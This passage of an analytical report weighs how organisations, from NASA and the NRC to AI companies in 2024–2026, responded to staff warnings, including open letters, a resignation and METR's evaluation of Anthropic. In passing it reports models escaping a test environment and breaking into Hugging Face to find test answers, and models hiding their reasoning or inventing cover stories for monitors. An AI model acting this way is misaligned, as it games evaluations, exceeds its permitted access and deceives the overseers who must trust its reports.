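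The engineers had also made a weaker case than their data allowed. They had compared only the flights with O-ring damage. The commission added the flights without damage and found that all four flights at or below 63°F had damage, but only three of the 20 at or above 66°F did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Better analysis might have changed the decision, although managers who demand proof of failure can also reject good statistics.

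In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry after foam had damaged its wing at launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The accident board found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

### The nuclear regulator's differing opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with its technical decisions. The employee normally tries to settle the disagreement informally first, then submits a written differing professional opinion that sets out the existing position, the employee's alternative and the likely consequences if the agency does not adopt that alternative. A small panel that took no part in the original decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose one of the panel's members. A senior manager must then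 issue a written decision, which the employee can appeal to a more senior official. The NRC can publish the case file if the employee agrees and the contents are not sensitive.

The agency's dissent process suits honest disagreement much better than a fraud hotline does, because the employee does not have to allege misconduct. But the agency knows who wrote the dissent, and staff rarely use the process. The panel can also see all the confidential evidence, and an AI company would have to give its reviewers similar access for its own version to work.

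A warning can get a full answer without changing the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. A panel examined his case and disagreed, and the responsible manager accepted its view. The agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

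Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success, but only after about ten years. He began warning in 1991 that cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators could fail during an accident. In 2001 the agency's independent advisory committee found merit in several of his concerns. The NRC planned further research but did not withdraw the repair rules he had criticised.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

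The State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, after diplomats protested against the war in Vietnam and Cambodia. American staff can use it to send senior officials a signed message that disagrees with foreign policy. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house advisers, must normally acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Department rules forbid retaliation.

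Staff reportedly sent about 120 messages in the channel's first four decades, or about three a year. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, which the Obama administration did not carry out. About 1,000 people signed a 2017 message against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should "get with the program" or leave. Courts later blocked the order.

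In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a message warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left, and urging a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read it and replied. The administration announced evacuation flights for Afghan allies the day after the warning, but it had already been preparing them, so it is unclear whether the warning changed anything. Kabul fell a month later. The State Department resisted giving the message to Congress, and let committee members read a redacted version only in 2023. Keeping such messages confidential may encourage staff to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the replies.

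### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential reports of hazards and their own mistakes. Analysts read each report and can call the author with questions. They remove identifying details before adding the report to a database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert whoever can correct it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA.

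The FAA also generally does not penalise people for accidental violations they report to NASA within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA says it has never revealed who filed a report.

NASA's system has received more than two million reports, so it clearly gets people to speak up. Its effect on safety is harder to measure, because recipients of an alert do not have to act, and aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Like reports of fraud, its reports mostly concern past events, which are easier to check than forecasts.

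### What anonymous employee reviews predict

Staff opinion can contain useful information whether or not managers respond to it. Clifton Green and colleagues (2019) analysed more than a million reviews of about 1,200 listed US companies from Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously review their employers. Shares in companies whose ratings had improved most outperformed those whose ratings had fallen most by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point a month. The effect came mainly from current employees, and from their views of senior management and career opportunities.

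Kelly Huang, Meng Li and Stanimir Markov (2020) examined employees' predictions about their own companies' prospects. The average prediction helped forecast later performance, particularly bad news, and was more informative when it drew on more employees with more varied jobs.

Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang (2022) studied misconduct, which is closer to a doubt about a safety claim. They used the text of reviews to estimate each company's risk of breaking the law. The estimates improved predictions of later violations, even after accounting for the company's size, industry, past violations and press coverage. The estimates also predicted future whistleblower complaints.

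None of these studies measured whether managers had read the reviews, so they cannot show that managers ignored a warning. The outcomes they examined are also far more common than AI catastrophes. But they do undermine the argument that anonymous opinions are just grievances, and suggest that a published average can be informative even if many individual answers are not.

### Why people remember the ignored warnings

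Famous cases make managers look worse at listening than they may be. Suppose staff raise 100 serious warnings that are correct. Managers act on 70 of them, and each of the 30 they ignore leads to a disaster. Anyone who studied only the disasters would find an ignored warning before every one and conclude that managers never listen, although they acted on 70% of the correct warnings.

The other 970 warnings leave little trace. Nobody investigates the 720 false alarms that managers ignored. The 250 warnings they acted on all end in a delay or repair, without a disaster, so it is often impossible to tell the 70 real dangers from the 180 false alarms.

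Some corrections eventually become public. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier rechecked his design for the Citicorp tower in Manhattan after a student's question and concluded that a strong storm could bring it down. Welders strengthened the joints at night. The public learned of the danger only in 1995, and later analysis suggested that LeMessurier may have overestimated it.

NASA also corrected itself in 2009, when it delayed a launch of the shuttle Discovery. A valve had cracked on the previous shuttle flight, and engineers could not say how much damage a loose fragment might do on the next one. A review that lasted more than 12 hours ended without approval to launch. After more tests, Discovery flew safely that March. The delay is much less famous than the Challenger disaster, partly because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

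False alarms can also make the next warning less persuasive. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept O-ring damage because flight after flight returned safely. Each safe return seemed to show that the damage was tolerable, but the crew might only have been lucky. An AI company that has released several models without a catastrophe could make the same mistake.

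### What the successful warnings had in common

| Warning | Did the decision-makers hear it? | Did they answer it? | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger engineers, 1986 | Marshall did; the most senior officials did not | Yes, by demanding more proof | No |
| Hopenfeld on reactor tubes, 1991 | Yes | Yes, after about ten years | Partly: more research, but the repair rules stayed |
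| Shuttle valve, 2009 | Yes | Yes, with more tests | Yes, NASA delayed the launch |
| Peck on Diablo Canyon, 2013 | Yes | Yes, twice | No |
| Embassy staff in Kabul, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The warnings that most clearly succeeded gave someone a specific claim to check. LeMessurier could recalculate the wind loads, and NASA could test the valve. The experiment with 301 professionals also suggests that detail helps, since fuller reports received larger budgets. The evidence for being specific is moderately good, but it favours reports with facts over bare doubts.

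It also helped if the warning reached someone who could stop the activity. This is mostly common sense, and the evidence is a few cases. The Challenger commission's view that senior officials would have delayed the launch if the warning had reached them is plausible but can't be tested. Requiring a reply is not enough by itself, as Peck and the diplomats found, but it creates a record that others can examine later.

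The huge number of reports NASA receives is strong evidence that protecting people from punishment leads to more reports. There is much less evidence that it makes managers act on them. On credibility, laboratory studies consistently find that people give more weight to advice they have reason to think is good, but few have tested this on executives with money at stake.

Who bears the burden of proof may matter most, although the evidence comes from one agency. In the Challenger and Columbia cases, engineers had to show that something was unsafe. In 2009, those who wanted to launch had to show that the valve was acceptable, and uncertainty was enough to delay the launch. An AI company could adopt the 2009 rule by requiring managers to justify a "low" rating again whenever a set share of informed staff reject it, without asking the doubters to prove that the model is dangerous.

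## What followed when AI company staff voiced doubts

The Challenger commission could question the managers who had overruled the engineers, but outsiders who want to know how AI companies responded to staff doubts have mostly had to compare the dates of warnings and responses. A response that follows a warning may have had another cause, such as a security breach, or the company may already have planned it. The best-documented cases are two open letters, a resignation and a news report based on unnamed sources. In one other case, an outside evaluator spoke to staff, saw the company's secrets and published its own judgement.

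### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of dangers ranging from greater inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They revealed no test results, and pointed out that the companies had already acknowledged such risks. Their main complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and that whistleblower laws focused on illegal acts.

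The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous process for raising concerns, and support a culture of open criticism. They would also promise not to retaliate against staff who shared confidential information after other processes had failed. The last principle is the most demanding because it would protect disclosures as well as opinions.

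Verma and Tiku report in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment. Two changes at OpenAI came before the letter and so cannot be credited to it. The company had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit agreements in May, after press reports about them. It had also announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, as VentureBeat noted at the time.

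The letter's later influence is harder to trace. OpenAI's current policy includes an anonymous reporting line, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Both measures resemble what the signatories wanted, but by 2026 California law required large developers to offer an anonymous channel, so OpenAI's reporting line may not be a result of the letter.

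AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* is inconsistent about the letter's effect on legislation. It credits the signatory Daniel Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53 and the proposed federal whistleblower bill in one passage, but calls the direct link unknown in another. The second description is better supported. Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, by leaving OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement. That made his doubts credible, but it doesn't show that lawmakers acted because of them.

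### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, a much larger and more senior group signed a milder statement. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

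On the first day 1,134 people signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list that a GitHub user saved that day. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, along with recruiters and sales staff. The total had passed 1,300 by September.

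In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz relays an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and covered all kinds of jobs, so the share among researchers could be considerably higher.

Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, but nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. The list gives only their employers, not their reasons. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or protect their chances of a job elsewhere.

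The statement is weak evidence about any particular safety claim, because it doesn't mention a model, a test or a risk rating. An employee could sign it and still think "low" was the right rating for every current model. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 staff think the rating is too low. If 12% of them and 9% of the other 800 sign, the list will have 24 doubters and 72 others. Only a quarter of the signatories would then doubt the rating, compared with a fifth of all staff.

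Vague wording probably helped the organisers get so many signatures. Mowshowitz praises them for drafting something that people with very different estimates of the danger could support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the result was "softpedaling". He objected that time to "address emerging risks" could mean either time to stop models from breaking out of test environments or time to prevent machines from replacing humanity.

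Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement by the next day. Doing so did not require either company to change anything until governments acted. Anthropic had made much the same argument a month earlier in *When AI builds itself*, a paper on how far its models were already speeding up its engineers' work. Its endorsement therefore shows that it agreed with its staff, but not that they had changed its mind.

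Both companies went further over the summer and took steps to pause some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes this partly to growing concern among staff. But the companies were also investigating their models' unauthorised actions. Shortly before the statement was published, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

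*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) links the slower training to these incidents. A break-in at another company would have been reason enough to pause, even if nobody had signed the statement. The pause was also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the statement, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

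Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement by name, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he believed, understood the stakes but were racing to build self-improving AI first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly. The passages Nolan quotes describe attitudes inside the two companies and contain no technical secrets.

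Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people pursues the aims its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

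Hubinger's number is more useful to an outsider than Coxon's general accusation, because it has a deadline and comes from someone who had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. But it doesn't necessarily contradict the company's ratings, because a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and someone who expects future models to be much more dangerous would put this year's risk even lower. Marks made a claim about what his colleagues believed, which a well-run staff survey could test.

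Anthropic's later responses are hard to attribute to Coxon. In the same month, Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models. But the company had endorsed the same idea in July, and it stayed in the race that Coxon had objected to. His resignation most clearly affected his colleagues, since Hubinger and Marks both responded directly to his post.

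Coxon gave up his job while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and probably lost any unvested shares. Hubinger and Marks risked their standing with managers, but their employer had already said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. An employee who disputed a particular test result would have had less protection.

### Unnamed sources in November 2026

The more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills for the Axios report of 24 November said that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had reportedly concealed their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. Because these claims describe unpublished results, they are closer to disclosures than to signals. The sources still withheld details that outsiders would need to judge how serious the problem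 was, such as which models failed, in how many tests, and under what conditions.

Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety. Several thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. Some of the article's sources worked outside the two companies, so the number of sources is not the number of worried staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by citing steps they had taken before the article came out, so the article cannot have caused them. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. The following week Amodei proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but this extended a position he had taken in September. By early December it was too soon to tell whether the article had changed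 either company's plans.

The sources avoided the immediate consequences of speaking under their own names, but they could still lose their jobs if their employers identified them. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees had seen the information.

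### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An employee who talks to a journalist must either withhold the evidence or break a promise of confidentiality. An evaluator authorised by the company can avoid this problem by hearing from staff, examining the evidence and publishing a conclusion.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. In May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey. This time it combined about 15 staff interviews with internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

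In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that six people received this access, along with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public measure, which combined benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

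METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two, as the public version did. In Anthropic's favour, it wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

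Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR wrote. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might hold the research back. Readers can't check this evidence, but they know what kind it was and that it mattered.

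This arrangement lets staff share secrets without breaching their contracts, because the evaluator is entitled to hear them. But METR asked about the speed of research and published its own estimate, so readers cannot tell how many of the people it interviewed doubted the August report. If managers know which 15 people attended the interviews, they could also more easily guess who voiced a doubt.

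Other details affect how far outsiders should trust METR's judgement. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

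Lawmakers have had no more success than other outsiders in seeing the redacted evidence. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. The company replied that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on evaluators' opaque judgement.

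Five days after METR's publication, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Before the filing, Cotra had publicly said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

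Despite the timing, METR may not have forced the announcement. Anthropic was nine days from listing its shares and had legal reasons to tell investors about an important change. It also had its own data, and it had seen METR's findings before the public did because it had to review them for redactions. If METR influenced the decision, it may have done so weeks earlier in private. The company also gave expected progress as its reason, whereas Cotra thought existing progress was already enough.

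### The White House accord's auditors

Similar outside checks may soon become more common. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

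It is not publicly confirmed whether these auditors will interview staff, and the pledge, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), leaves this open. The qualities Anthropic says it wants in evaluators include expertise in how tests of AI models can go wrong and financial independence from the company. Anthropic agreed METR's access separately, so that access does not indicate what the other companies will allow.

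Interviews would make an audit much more likely to reveal doubts about a safety claim. An auditor who can choose which employees to interview, without a manager present, might hear objections that staff were afraid to write down and that a review of documents would miss. The auditor could then publish how many interviewees thought a rating was too low, without disclosing names or test results.

### Why known cases overstate success

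AIWI's review of AI and technology whistleblowers describes six named cases, and in each one some change at the company followed. Besides Kokotajlo, the six include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China that the company later abandoned. Timnit Gebru was forced out of Google after a dispute over her research on AI's risks, and the company later set up a responsible AI unit. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

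"Some change" covers very different results. Google's search engine project ended, while Microsoft kept selling its image generator and updated some of its safety features. Three of the six people who voiced doubts founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but has not found another job.

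Even in a random sample, six successes out of six would be consistent with a true success rate of only about 61%, which would produce that result about one time in 20. This sample wasn't random. AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and selected 22, of which 16 involved anonymous sources. It used public information, so it could not include an employee whose manager ignored a warning and who never mentioned it again.

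Suppose staff raise 200 concerns and the company changes something in response to 20 of them. If the public later hears about 18 of those 20 successes but only nine of the 180 failures, two-thirds of the cases it knows about will be successes, although the true rate was 10%. Accident inquiries have the opposite bias, so neither kind of sample can be used to estimate how often managers listen.

AIWI also concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, based on 16 anonymous cases it found in a single year. This might be true, but AIWI chose which cases to include, so comparing the two totals doesn't establish a trend.

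The review is better evidence that documents have an effect than that opinions do. AIWI credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping online safety laws in the EU and the UK. In another of its cases, insiders leaked Meta's rules allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. Someone who says only that a risk rating is too low gives officials much less to act on.

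### How the cases differ

| Case | People | Seniority | Specificity | Cost to the senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 | Current and former staff, mostly researchers and engineers | Clear demands, but no facts about particular models | High for some: Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | From recruiters to a chief executive | Low: no model, test or rating | Usually low, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
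| Coxon and two colleagues, 2026 | 3 | A researcher and two team leaders | Moderate: one probability with a deadline | Coxon's job, and some risk to his colleagues' standing |
| Sources for Axios, 2026 | More than two dozen | Mostly unknown | Moderate: kinds of failure, but no detailed results | Possible dismissal if identified |
| Staff interviewed by METR, 2026 | About 15 | Staff with relevant knowledge | High for METR, low for the public | Probably low, because Anthropic authorised the interviews |

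The statement with the most signatures was also one of the least specific, and each added detail would probably have driven some signatories away. Senior signatories made the July statement more newsworthy but the company's response less informative. When a chief executive signs a statement and his company then endorses it, the endorsement is almost no evidence of whether he listens to junior staff.

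Personal sacrifice is no better as a guide to results. Coxon gave up much more than most of the July signatories, yet they got a faster and more favourable response. They had asked for something their employers could support without slowing down, whereas he had accused his employer of acting irresponsibly. Five cases are far too few to separate the effects of number, seniority, detail and personal sacrifice, especially as the last four happened within five months, at overlapping companies, during the same series of security incidents.

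### Did publicity move the companies?

Just before the first letter, OpenAI dropped its long-standing non-disparagement clause within days of the first press reports about it. This is the strongest evidence that publicity can change an AI company's behavior, since no security breach or new law explains the decision better. People who think publicity works can also point to the summer's pauses in training, which Nolan linked partly to staff concern.

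Others suspect that the companies endorse what already suits them. Mowshowitz, who rejects this view, mentions critics who dismissed the July statement as driven by profit. Their suspicion has some basis, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses less if the government makes everyone slow down. Until then, the company can support the idea and continue as before. Anthropic's record fits this explanation, since the company had argued for such tools before its staff signed anything.

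A company could endorse the July statement out of either sincere concern or self-interest, so observers learn more from what it does against its interests. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to give METR access is more impressive than its support for the statement, because that access led to published criticism of Anthropic's risk report two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic chose what to redact, and being open to inspection may have reassured some investors.

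Staff may also have persuaded executives long before either letter. Amodei and the chief scientists who signed in July worked with many of the other signatories, and could have been hearing the same worries in meetings for months. If so, they had already changed their minds by the time they made public statements, and comparing the dates of letters and announcements would not reveal that earlier change.
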